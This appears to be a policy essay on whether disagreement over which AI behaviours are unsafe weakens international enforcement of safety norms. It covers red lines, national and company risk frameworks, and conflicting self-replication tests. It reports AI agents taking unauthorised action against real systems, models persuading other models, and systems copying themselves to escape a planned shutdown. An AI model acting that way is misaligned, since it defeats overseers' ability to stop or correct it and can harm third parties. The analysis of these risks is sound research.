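# Does disagreement over which AI behaviours are unsafe limit international enforcement of AI safety norms?

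## What is disputed, and what enforcing a safety norm involves

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what AI systems must not do, or about what their developers must do to prevent it. Most are not legally binding. Enforcing a norm means penalising or preventing violations. Within a country, a regulator can fine a company or order it to switch a system off. Nobody has that power between countries, so enforcement depends on what other governments are willing to do, and they do not fully agree on which AI behaviours are dangerous.

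A short list of candidates came out of a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part, all of them winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed five red lines, meaning behaviours or uses of AI that a norm forbids outright:

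- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
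- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four lines.

The statement binds no government. The scientists presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). By the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the signatories were concentrating on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Beijing list is good evidence of what experts from rival countries can agree on, but much weaker evidence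 of what their governments would accept. Much of the agreement also depends on single words such as "unduly", which leaves open how much influence a system may gain.

A norm on cyberattacks could forbid a capability, a behaviour or a use. A capability is what a system could do, such as find a flaw in a bank's software and write code to exploit it. A behaviour is what the system does, such as breaking into the bank during another task because that was the quickest route. A use is what people do with the system, such as a criminal gang directing it to attack the bank. A model can have the capability for years and never show the behaviour. The Beijing list mixes capabilities and behaviours. Its cyberattack line forbids being able to carry out attacks, while its power-seeking line forbids taking certain actions. Two governments that endorsed the list could still disagree over whether a model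 violates it by breaking into practice networks if it has never touched a real one.

Some AI systems have already acted outside practice networks. In ten test runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen events in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took unauthorised action against real systems and people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

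The choice of target also determines when enforcement can begin. A regulator can test for a capability before a model goes on sale, but can punish a use only after someone has misused the model. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, and counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The later *Global Call for AI Red Lines* focuses mainly on capabilities, so the international debate and the national rules largely have different targets. Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions have no provision for detecting a breach.

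### Three disagreements

Suppose a group of states has agreed that no AI system may break into computers without their owners' permission. A company in country A uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network. The agent finds a connection to a hospital in country B, enters the hospital's network, and copies patient records before an engineer stops it.

The governments may disagree over the rule itself, either whether it should forbid such behaviour or what counts as a violation. Country A argues that the norm covers only attacks a system starts without instructions, and in this case an employee had asked for a security test. Country B replies that any entry without the owner's permission is a violation. A third government never liked the rule, because the same skill helps defenders find weaknesses in their own networks.

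Even if everyone accepts country B's reading, they may still disagree over the finding, which is whether this system crossed the agreed line in this case. Country A's investigators might conclude that a human intruder used the company's account, while country B's conclude from the same logs that the agent was responsible. Researchers testing AI systems for self-replication have reached conflicting verdicts in much the same way.

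Even if nobody doubts that the agent did it, governments can still disagree about what others may do in response and who may do it. Country A offers to fine the company. Country B wants the model switched off everywhere and, when country A refuses, considers disabling the data centre that runs it. The other governments agree that country B has a grievance but would still treat an attack on the data centre as the worse offence.

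Political scientists have studied disputes like these over older norms, and their work suggests that what a dispute is about matters more than whether there is one. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, separate disputes over a norm's application (whether it covers a given case and what it requires there) from disputes over its validity (whether anyone should be bound by it at all). Disputes over application are routine, since no drafter foresees every case, and they often make a norm clearer, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat it as a sign of decay when violations become widespread and other states stop describing them as violations. A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (2023), compares four contemporary cases, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling, with two historical ones. It reaches a similar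 result, but adds that a norm survives disputes over its application only as long as they do not become permanent. The book covers only six cases, and none concerns a technology that changes from month to month.

Disagreement over the rule can concern either its validity or its application. The government that never liked the ban on break-ins is contesting its validity, whereas country A accepts the ban but disputes what it covers. If the theory carries over to AI, contesting the ban's validity should do more damage than disputing its scope. Disagreement over the finding concerns application, and should do lasting harm only if it never ends. That could easily happen with AI, because the question may come up again with a new model before anyone has settled it for the old one.

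Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* offers a more useful way to divide disagreement over the response. It separates the justification each side in a legal dispute gives from the action that side says follows from it, since others may accept one and reject the other. Stimmer begins with the British ambassador to the United Nations during the 2003 Iraq war, who later told an inquiry that opposite opinions on the war's legality could both persist because international law has no supreme court. Opposite opinions on country B's claim to a right over country A's data centre could persist for the same reason.

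Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect precise norms to provoke fewer disputes over application, but a precise norm can also miss the danger it is meant to prevent. This problem came up repeatedly in the 25 interviews with AI experts behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees were divided over a red line on AI systems that automate AI research, and even supporters saw trouble in specifying it. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger, one of them said. A score on a named test is easy to check, but a government can fairly object that the score is not what anyone fears. More precise drafting may therefore shift the dispute from whether the rule was broken to whether it is the right rule. The interviewees were not a random sample, so their split doesn't measure opinion in the field, but the difficulty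 they describe does not depend on how many of them raised it.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of an expert council on AI, says a red line should be clear, obviously justified, and the same everywhere. It concedes that several of its candidate red lines do not meet these criteria. Whether a system has given useful advice on weapons depends on what the person asking already knows and intends, and countries differ on what counts as defamation or discrimination.

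Governments can also agree on a rule while disagreeing about its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. One signatory might want the cap because it fears losing control of AI systems, meaning that a system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot readily stop it. Another might worry about engineered pandemics or unemployment. They can sign the same text, but their disagreement will surface when someone proposes raising the cap.

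### Enforcement measures, from publicity to force

A government that believes another country has let an AI system violate a safety norm can respond in many ways, which differ in severity and in whose consent they require.

| Measure | In the hospital case | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Country B publishes its evidence | Nobody's |
| Market ban | Country B bars the company's products from its territory | Nobody's |
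| Export controls and sanctions | Country B stops selling chips to country A or freezes the company's assets | Nobody's, but other suppliers must join in for the measure to bite |
| Suspended cooperation | Country B stops keeping its own side of the agreement | Nobody's, once there is an agreement to suspend |
| Inspection, or remote disabling of chips | Inspectors enter the data centre, or treaty partners switch off its chips | Country A's, usually given in advance by treaty |
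| United Nations Security Council measures | The Council orders sanctions or authorises force | Nine of fifteen members, with no permanent member voting against |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Country B disables the data centre | In law, country A's or the Council's, unless country B is acting in self-defence |

Proposals for AI agreements draw on every row. The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, put the burden of proof on developers, and make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. A later IDAIS text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also proposes tying market access to compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a similar scheme in which certified states would restrict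 trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A market ban of this kind does not need the target state's permission, but its force depends on the size of the market.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model. Under that treaty, a violator can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, face diplomatic isolation and be referred to the Security Council. The suggested equivalents for AI include self-deactivating chips and revoking licences to use computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a looser arrangement in which hardware only confirms that states are keeping the rules. If one state stops complying, the others retaliate by other means, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. That threat is credible, but carrying it out makes the world more dangerous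 for everyone, including the states that kept the rules.

The harshest measures appear in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its parties would accept in advance enforcement ranging from trade restrictions and sanctions to cyber sabotage, seizure and military action. Finke assumes much weaker powers, arguing that if signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Enforcement would then rely mostly on publicity, which depends heavily on agreement about what is unsafe, because a state loses little standing over conduct that its audience does not regard as a violation.

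The finding also matters under international law. A state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as declining to trade where no treaty obliges it to. It may also take countermeasures, which are peaceful acts that would normally be unlawful, if another state has first wronged it by breaking a legal obligation. Breaking a non-binding norm is not enough by itself. If country B takes a countermeasure and turns out to be wrong about what the agent did, country B has broken international law. The United Nations Charter forbids military force, and the recognised exceptions are the consent of the government concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence.

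Unilateral intervention means coercive action by one state, or a few, against AI activity in another state without that state's consent or collective authorisation. Sabotage and air strikes qualify. Sanctions qualify if they are coercive, as when a state cuts off another country's banks until that country closes a laboratory. A state that stops buying a product is exercising a right over its own market.

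Restraint means declining to intervene coercively without collective authorisation. Under restraint, country B can still publish the logs, ban the company's products, demand an inspection, take the case to the Security Council and repair the hospital's defences. But it gives up the option of stopping the system itself if these measures all fail.

### Other explanations for weak enforcement

Weak enforcement of AI norms has at least four possible causes besides disagreement, so it is not in itself a sign that disagreement is to blame.

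Competition is the most familiar obstacle to enforcement. A government that thinks a rival is about to overtake it may tolerate AI behaviour at home that it considers dangerous. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States and China each see the other as the problem.

Poor verification also limits enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts as a verification mechanism any tool or procedure that makes one side surer the other is keeping to the agreement, and treats enforcement as a separate matter. The distinction is useful because states may detect a violation without acting on it, or miss one they would have acted on. However, verification overlaps with disagreement over the finding. Two countries that would agree if both had the full logs lack verification, whereas two that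 have the same logs and still reach opposite conclusions disagree about the finding itself.

Unequal power can also limit enforcement. Schwab and colleagues point out that most countries must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. Such a country may be certain that a violation has occurred but have no way to penalise it. *International Norm Disputes* offers a partial parallel. The relative power of a norm's challengers mattered in its two historical cases, whereas in the contemporary ones the shift to disputing the norm's validity came from perceptions that international institutions were unfair.

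The last alternative is that states use the disagreement as an excuse. Stimmer assumes that states interpret norms strategically, choosing the reading that suits them from those others will accept. A government unwilling to restrain its own industry therefore has reason to claim that the science is unsettled. States can also pretend to agree. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents, a White House blueprint concerned with discrimination and ineffective systems and a Californian bill concerned with mass casualties, and shows that a model could meet either standard while failing the other. Wang argues that such a flexible term lets groups work together without agreeing, and lets commercial and political interests use it to disguise their aims. Governments that all profess support for "AI safety" may therefore agree on less than it appears.

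Disagreement matters in itself only if removing the dispute, with everything else unchanged, would change enforcement. The best evidence would come from comparing two norms between the same rivals, equally easy to verify and with the same balance of power, where the governments agree about one hazard but not the other. Real cases seldom match that closely, so researchers have to use less direct evidence. If every government can see what happened and the response still stalls over whether it was a violation, poor verification is not the reason. A split among countries that have no leading AI developer is hard to explain by competition, because they have no lead to protect. A government that sincerely believes its reading of a rule, rather than using it as an excuse, will apply it to its own companies and to allies and rivals alike, even when doing so goes against its interests. Disagreement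 would seem less important if states agreed on the hazard, saw the violation and had the means to punish it, but did nothing. The same would be true if scientists settled a dispute with a test that both sides accepted, and enforcement became no stronger.

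## What governments and developers list as dangerous

Governments and companies publish lists of what they consider dangerous, so official documents are the easiest place to look for disagreement over the rule. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. The researchers read each document in its original language and tagged every relevant passage with the risk or form of governance it dealt with, which gave them 241 Chinese and 189 American passages. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of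 the material concurred, "moderate" if there was some shared understanding with key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
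| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality, which hardly anyone proposes to enforce with sanctions, and least about several tools that enforcement would need, such as disclosure, liability and controls on computing power.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the overlap between American and Chinese documents varied widely across the hazards in "dangerous capabilities", the category closest to the proposed red lines. The overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), though American documents mentioned the danger more often. There was some common ground on cyberattacks. Both sides worried about AI that writes malware or attacks by itself, but the Americans also worried about AI improving their adversaries'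 cyber capabilities. Persuasion, self-replication and the evasion of human control were mainly American concerns, though Chinese documents mentioned the last two a few times.

Coding a government's documents cannot reveal its intentions. In 2024 a Chinese standard on generative AI mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft did not. The deletion doesn't show whether officials had stopped worrying about this, moved the subject to another document, or preferred not to discuss it in public. The study left out international declarations to see what each country told its own people, but governments also have reasons not to be fully candid at home. A government can also name a danger without committing to spend money on preventing it. The American half of the study is further weakened because 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them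 from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if a model crosses a set threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a table of twelve developers' frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Nine of the companies are American, and the others are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

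Eleven of the twelve lists cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware, although Anthropic was still assessing the latter. There is less agreement on other risks. Six lists cover AI that automates AI research, and six cover some form of autonomy, misalignment or loss of control. Three mention manipulation and two mention discrimination. Meta's list covers only cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

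The companies also prescribe different responses to similar findings. If a model reaches Meta's "critical" level, Meta will stop developing it, while OpenAI will halt development until the model has stronger safeguards. Microsoft also has a "critical" level, but responds with further review and mitigation. At its top level, NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and an independent committee's approval. All four companies operate under American law and compete in the same market, so disagreement over the response exists even within one country.

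A list of dangers is of little use to an enforcer if nobody can tell when a model has reached a dangerous threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, others could have a reason to lower theirs.

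These scores measure what companies commit to in writing, which may be more or less than what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. Vague commitments can still undermine enforcement. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that many frameworks never connect a capability to the harm it might do, so a reader has to infer the acceptable level of risk from the response the company has chosen.

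None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies made joint safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. In November 2026, staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI to publish a fuller document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), on models that anyone can download. A company cannot recall such a model once people have copied it. This matters especially to China, whose developers lead in releasing these models.

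### The European and Chinese frameworks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

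China's national framework covers a wider range of risks. The current version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the country's main standards committee for cybersecurity. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026. The framework sorts risks by whether they arise in the model itself, in its applications or in the wider effects on society. The English text gives about ten pages to risks in applications, six to those in the model and three to the wider effects. Like its two predecessors, the framework is guidance.

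One of the five principles in the current Chinese document is to ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction could exceed human foresight and control. This is a stronger concern than Siddiqui and colleagues found in the Chinese documents of early 2024. By 2025, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had found growing concern in the previous version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on "information content". Meanwhile, the Trump administration avoided the word "safety". The gap that Siddiqui and colleagues measured on loss of control has probably narrowed, and may have reversed at government level.

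A third list comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. This list is much closer to the Beijing scientists' red lines and to the European Code than to China's own national framework. The result of comparing "the Chinese view" with "the Western view" therefore depends on which Chinese document is used.

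### An example: manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is an example of how unstable these lists can be. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues collected documents a few months later and found that concern about persuasion was widespread among American developers, but that few in China recognised it as a dangerous capability. They added that Chinese regulators had long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public, and that they might come to see AI persuasion the same way.

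In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of its framework, leaving biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules. That year Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, the European Code made it one of the four risks to assess, and the Shanghai laboratory included it among its seven. NVIDIA and G42 list it too. OpenAI has signed the European Code, so it must assess for European regulators a risk it no longer tracks under its own framework.

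The dispute seems to be about whether persuasion is a catastrophic danger, like biological weapons, or a misuse that ordinary terms of service can handle, like spam and fraud. Rivalry between states does not explain it well, since the EU and a Chinese state laboratory agree with each other and two American companies in the same business do not.

The Shanghai laboratory's first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), rated the risk from AI models as green, yellow or red. Green allows routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red means suspending development or deployment. For persuasion and manipulation, most models were rated yellow because they were effective at changing people's opinions, and none was rated red. In the human experiments, which used conversations on nine controversial topics, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

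The updated version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on their ability to persuade other AI models. In one experiment, each model tried to reverse another model's opinion. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate, 82.2 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 98.8 percent. In a second experiment, on manipulating a vote, Doubao had the highest rate, 94.4 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 65.3 percent. A regulator might therefore clear Doubao and stop Claude if it set a threshold on the first test, but do the reverse if it used the second.

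It is also doubtful whether either test measures manipulation. Liu and colleagues define the danger as a significant shift in opinion, especially one achieved by unfair or hidden influence and against the target's interests. But the first experiment counts any shift in the intended direction as a success, so a good argument scores the same as a lie. The listeners were also AI models, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the persuaders' success to the tendency of such models to comply with whoever is talking to them. Their remedy, training the listener to resist persuasion, cut the average change of opinion by 62 percent in one small model and 49 percent in a larger one, without making any persuader less persuasive. The experiments show that models can readily sway one another, but they don't settle what a ban on manipulating people should cover.

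### Political content

Better tests might ease the dispute over manipulation, but they are unlikely to ease the one over political content, because the two governments want opposite things. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out the safety requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists risks that providers must guard against, including content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. On this view, a model that discusses Taiwan's status as an open question is unsafe.

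In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It criticized the models for, among other things, repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading, which they did about four times as often as American models. On some questions, therefore, a model cannot satisfy both governments, because the answer that passes a Chinese assessment counts against it in an American one. Both governments describe the result as a matter of safety or security.

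By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, this is the more damaging kind of dispute because it concerns the rule's validity. Sharing logs or test results would not help, since both sides may already agree on what the model said. But the dispute need not spread to other hazards. Each government can keep unwelcome products out of its own market without the other's agreement, and the two can share a rule on biological weapons without sharing one on political speech.

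Disagreement over political content is more likely to affect shared safety concerns when one evaluation covers both. The American evaluation also reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to trick into obeying malicious requests, a weakness that Chinese regulators have their own reasons to dislike. Beijing could more easily dismiss this finding as propaganda because it appeared beside a complaint about political narratives. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations concentrated more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities relevant to national security, so an American official could reasonably question whether a Chinese safety certificate covers those capabilities.

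### What experts and large companies call dangerous

Experts outside government do not draw up the same list either. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Delphi study, a survey that put the same questions to 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds. They rated 24 risks for 2025 to 2030 and expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety), weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

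Two of their top five, racing and the centralisation of power, are missing from the company frameworks. This may be partly because a company can test a model for knowledge of pathogens but not for its effect on the balance of power. Another possible reason is that few governments or companies want to list their own ambitions as a hazard.

Saeri and colleagues then searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether they acknowledged the same risks. Of the hundred largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, and the sample excluded several leading developers because they were not publicly listed. The study breaks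 its results down by sector and role rather than by country, so it provides little evidence on whether experts in rival states disagree. It does suggest that companies and specialists can differ at least as much as governments do.

### The claim that the major powers agree on four extreme risks

By contrast, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argued in a July 2026 report that the important agreement already exists, because policymakers in very different political systems are converging on the same few dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on this argument republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. According to the article, governments are also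 converging on a compute threshold, pre-release testing and incident reporting.

The lists above allow a rough check. The company figures in this table come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the last column comes from Siddiqui and colleagues.

| Risk | Company frameworks, out of 12 | European Code | Shanghai AI Laboratory | US and Chinese documents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 11 | Listed | Listed | Quite strong overlap |
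| Cyberattacks | 11 | Listed | Listed | Some common ground |
| Manipulation | 3 | Listed | Listed | Mainly an American concern |
| Loss of control | 6 (9 with automated AI research) | Listed | Listed under several headings | Mainly an American concern |

The claim holds up well for biological and chemical weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where governments agree about the hazard but not about a rule that would bind themselves. Most want to stop criminals from using advanced models to automate attacks, but some want to keep doing it themselves. The GCSP article itself mentions hostile states that have done so.

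The evidence is mixed for manipulation and loss of control. The article introduces all four risks as undisputed, then describes the last as the most debated and the hardest to define. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a group of mostly Chinese organisations with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It calls for forward-looking assessment of catastrophic risks, including loss of control, deception and self-replication, because the conditions that might trigger them remain "insufficiently understood".

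The article's evidence of agreement comes partly from developers rather than governments. For China it relies in part on the Shanghai laboratory's framework, and for the United Arab Emirates on the framework of G42, a company. For the United States it cites bills under debate and an executive order of June 2026, under which developers would voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. The article also cites a planned American and Chinese protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. This is real common ground, but the protocol would govern who may use a model without settling what the model itself may do.

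If nearly every government and developer already accepts that AI must not help people build biological weapons, disagreement over that rule cannot be the main reason no international body enforces it. Part of the reason is probably that many governments would not hear of a violation even if they were ready to act on one. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

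### Agreement on a rule without agreement on its reasons

States could have different reasons for signing the computing cap that Finke describes. It would then be what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same rule or decision but disagree about the principles behind it. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas applied the idea to two groups of AI researchers, one worried about present harms such as bias and the other about the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They argued that the two groups could support many of the same policies without settling whose concerns came first. The same reasoning applies to states if they agree on an actual rule, not just on the label "AI safety" as in Wang's example.

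Agreements on a rule but not on the reasons for it appeal to diplomats, who may have only months to negotiate a text and no prospect of reconciling two political philosophies. These agreements are weak in cases the drafters did not foresee, because the parties then fall back on their separate reasons when they apply the rule.

Two governments could sign the same ban on AI that helps people make chemical weapons and still, in good faith, reach opposite findings on the same models. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused instead on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. Both approaches support a ban on AI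 that helps people make nerve agents, but they can judge the same model differently. A model that recites a dangerous recipe found in every university library fails the Chinese test because it has produced forbidden content, but it may pass the American one because it has added almost nothing to anyone's abilities. The results may be reversed for a model that refuses to print any recipe but helps a chemist work out why an experiment keeps failing.

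## Tests of one behaviour that reached different verdicts

Tests of self-replication, one of the Beijing scientists' red lines, have reached conflicting verdicts, which is an example of disagreement over the finding. An AI system replicates itself when it makes a working copy that keeps running without the original. A system that could do this freely might spread to many computers, and shutting down any one copy would then achieve little.

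In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the red line of self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers connected each model to a program that let it control a computer, told it to replicate itself on that machine, and did not intervene. They ran ten trials with each model. Llama produced a separate, working copy in five trials and Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused.

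OpenAI and Google had reached the opposite conclusion about their own models. According to Pan and colleagues, both companies gave their flagship models, o1 and Gemini 1.0, the lowest risk rating for self-replication because they found that the models could do few of the necessary sub-tasks. Yet both models ranked well above the two tested at Fudan on a public test of coding ability.

The Fudan group then repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

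*RepliBench*, a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, reached a different verdict. It divided self-replication into four areas: acquiring resources, copying the model's own files from where its developer keeps them, getting a copy to run on other computers, and keeping it running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five advanced models and concluded that none could yet complete the whole process, though models were getting better at parts of it.

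### What each group counted as replication

The Fudan group and the companies tested different models, so both may have been right. Pan and colleagues mainly used downloadable models because a system built on o1 could copy only the program around the model. The model would stay on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could switch off the original and the copy together. In the first Fudan study, the two models' files were in the folder where the system started work. A closed model would first have to steal its own files, which is one of the four areas RepliBench tests. A weak model can therefore pass the Fudan test while a much stronger one fails RepliBench.

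The groups also defined success differently. Pan and colleagues required a running copy with the same functions on a machine the system could already reach. Black and colleagues also asked whether a system could obtain computing power and keep its copies running. Pan and colleagues argue that their test is more demanding in one respect, because the copy must itself be able to replicate, whereas the companies' sub-tasks included work such as installing a different model. Testing the parts separately shows where a model gets stuck, but may miss a system that finds a way around the obstacle. Testing the whole process avoids this problem, but the result depends on how many obstacles the researchers include.

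The system faced few obstacles in the Fudan tests. Most of the trials took place on isolated machines with nobody trying to stop the system. The 2025 version added a login check and left some software for the system to install, but the system didn't have to rent a server or hide from an administrator.

Pan and colleagues also helped the models with prompts that made each one plan three steps ahead and set out what it had learned and what was still missing. They considered this a slight improvement on the companies' method. It is hard to say how much difference it made, because the companies had not published enough detail about their own tools for others to reproduce the tests.

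The most important difference for a red line is that a person told the Fudan systems to replicate. The Beijing red line applies only where human approval is missing, and an instruction to replicate is surely a form of approval. One government could argue that a system that copies itself on request no more violates the red line than backup software does. Another could answer that the next person to give the instruction might be a criminal. Pan and colleagues considered this danger when they tested whether a system could avoid being shut down. They acted as a malicious user who had arranged for the system to receive an order to replicate as soon as someone tried to switch it off.

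In their second study, which comes closer to what the red line describes, Pan and colleagues gave systems an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a plan to shut them down. They reported cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere without being told to. Unlike the headline figure of 11 systems out of 32, which is evidence of a capability, these cases are evidence of a behaviour.

The dispute did not divide along national lines. The Fudan group reported successful self-replication by both an American and a Chinese model. In its 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in the same city, rated most models green for self-replication, some reasoning models yellow, and none red. Rivalry between governments therefore does little to explain the conflicting verdicts, though a government that wanted to contest a finding could choose whichever test supported its position.

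### The UK incident of July 2026

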